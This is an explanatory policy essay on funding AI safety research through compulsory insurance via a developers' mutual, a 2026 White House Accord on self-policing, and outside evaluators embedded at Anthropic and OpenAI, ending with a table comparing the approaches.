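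### Insurance that pays for research

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to prevent them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a well-designed insurance requirement could in effect make developers pay for shared safety research. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the paper.)

The requirement would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, who would have to insure only against named catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of perhaps 6 to 10 percent of that amount. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide more than $500 million.

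The developers would then have a strong reason to form a mutual, which is an insurance company owned by its customers. If they couldn't agree on one, the government could force insurers to offer cover jointly, at a higher price. Either arrangement would probably have no competitors.

A mutual insurer would gain from research that no single developer would pay for. Suppose it has five developers as members, and a new method would cut each member's yearly chance of a $2 billion claim by half a percentage point. The method is worth $10 million a year to each member and $50 million to the mutual. If it costs $30 million a year, no member would pay for it alone, but the mutual would. The members would all contribute through their premiums, and none could stop paying without losing the insurance it needs to operate. Competing insurers would have less reason to fund the method, because a rival could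 wait until the method had made a developer safer, then win that developer's business with a lower premium.

The precedent is American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, reactor owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", because an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, do research and spread good practice. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers only INPO members, and INPO's inspection results affect their premiums. INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by giving the federal regulator damaging information about the company.

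Trout considers this an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation. Government pressure helped, because the federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence and the threat of tougher regulation gave owners a reason to cooperate. Much of INPO's work concerns running existing plants well, which is closer to careful deployment than to research. American utilities also mostly served separate areas at the time, so they lost little by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and may hold back what they know.

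An industry can also protect its reputation by hiding its faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, damaging facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. A mutual of AI developers might similarly pay for safer models while discouraging its members from publishing accident reports that outsiders could learn from.

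Trout also describes how an insurance requirement could fail:

- **Self-insurance.** If the law allowed captives, which are insurers that a company owns and that insure only that company, Google and Microsoft could use theirs. They would have no reason to pool research with rivals.
- **Exclusions and low limits.** If the law allowed insurers to exclude catastrophes, they would. If it required only about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm, they would probably sell it cheaply, wait for claims to come in, and do little research beforehand.
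- **The wrong liability rule.** Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry may then prefer not to fund research that would raise the standard. This problem mostly disappears if companies have to pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

Even a well-designed mutual would undervalue protection against the largest disasters. If an accident could cause $200 billion of harm and the insurance covered $2 billion, the mutual would count only a hundredth of the harm when deciding what research to fund. It would also have little reason to support a completely new way of building AI that did not apply to its members' current products. Trout still sees a need for public research grants, and expects a mutual to help most with work such as controlling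 untrustworthy AI agents and testing for dangerous abilities.

Like a compulsory fund, a mutual insurer might pay for safety research that only replaces what its members already do. But it can see what research they do, and it could refuse to insure a member that closed its safety team.

Premiums also need to depend on behaviour. In earlier work, Trout pointed out that the US government set reactor owners' fees for public indemnity by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner that ran its plant more carefully paid the same. An AI insurer that priced its policies only by model size would encourage developers to train smaller models, but not to make a model of a given size safer.

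### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with President Trump. The Accord is a single page, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

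1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it from outside.
4. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet and set standards, but the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also doesn't commit anyone to research. A company could meet all four points with tests that others wrote, though the standards meetings might lead the companies to develop some tests together.

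The Accord carries no penalty, so it barely changes what a developer gains by doing more. In the example of three developers, one refused to spend 3 on lowering its own risk because this was worth only 2 to it. A promise to spend the money makes a difference only if the developer would lose more than 1 by breaking it, perhaps because customers leave or Congress holds a hostile hearing. That loss will be small if outsiders can't tell whether the developer has kept its promise.

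Seven companies made eight similar commitments to the White House in July 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found that the companies were doing more to look for flaws in their models and to mark AI-generated content. But Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed their replies, said it wasn't clear whether they would have done this anyway. A law could penalize companies for breaking their commitments, and the Accord's signatories have written that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

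### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators make it harder for a developer to break a promise unnoticed. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to those its own risk assessors use. They can't see some material, such as customer data and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories before publishing, but can't block publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

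Other evaluators have less freedom. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where examiners from the regulator work inside the largest banks. Unlike a banking regulator, however, METR can't order the company to change course and can only tell the public what it has found.

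OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI followed up in November by signing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study or test AI models. Each organisation can see what it needs for a particular assessment, which may include source code and training data. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this.

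Others could use some of this research. Goodfire will study models while they are still in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and a rival that reads their reports might find the same gaps in its own tests. Anthropic's plan to spend heavily on safety may not be an increase. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, which is also one of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each. If Anthropic already spends $600 million a year on computing power for safety work, which is a rough estimate, it could meet that figure while cutting its budget.

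It also matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. That would make the evaluators more independent, but a developer could then rely on nonprofits to find faults it would otherwise have paid to find itself.

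Outsiders with good access can learn how quickly a developer is progressing, but the developer may still limit what they publish. In a separate study, METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had removed a lot from the report, making METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing the reasons for the speedup would help others go faster. That worry is sensible, but the removals mean the public has to take more on trust.

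Even with full access, evaluators can't settle every question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get test results that reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test. If every developer just buys more of the existing tests, there will be more reports, but predictions of what a model will do may not get much better.

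### What each approach raises, and whom it reaches

| Approach | What it mainly raises | Does it require new research? | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A club with conditional benefits | Whatever the members make the price of entry | Only if that price includes research | States and companies |
| The EU, California and New York laws | Testing and disclosure, with some care in deployment | No | Companies above certain thresholds that operate there |
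| Compulsory insurance through a mutual | Care in deployment and research on current products | No, but the mutual has reason to fund it | Developers that the law requires to insure |
| The Accord and embedded evaluators | Monitoring and outside scrutiny, with some published findings | No | Companies that volunteer |

For developers, the mutual insurer comes closest to fixing the shortage of research, because it would collect money from all of them and gain from each accident it prevented. It is also the least tested of these ideas in AI, since no government has required such cover. Legislators could add to existing laws more easily than they could create an insurer. They could require companies to report how much computing power they use for safety research, based on a common definition. This would cost companies little and show which of them do very little safety research.

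Laws and insurance do much less to address under-investment by governments. New York can fine a developer, but it can't fine Australia for underfunding its AI safety institute. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, which may include some of the most dangerous ones. Governments would have to press each other to invest through a club.

The EU could start such a club by giving weight only to test results from countries with a capable institute that shares its methods. Governments that want their companies to enter the European market quickly would then have a reason to fund one. This would work better on Britain, Canada or South Korea than on a country with no developers. That country would need a different reward, such as time on the club's computers.
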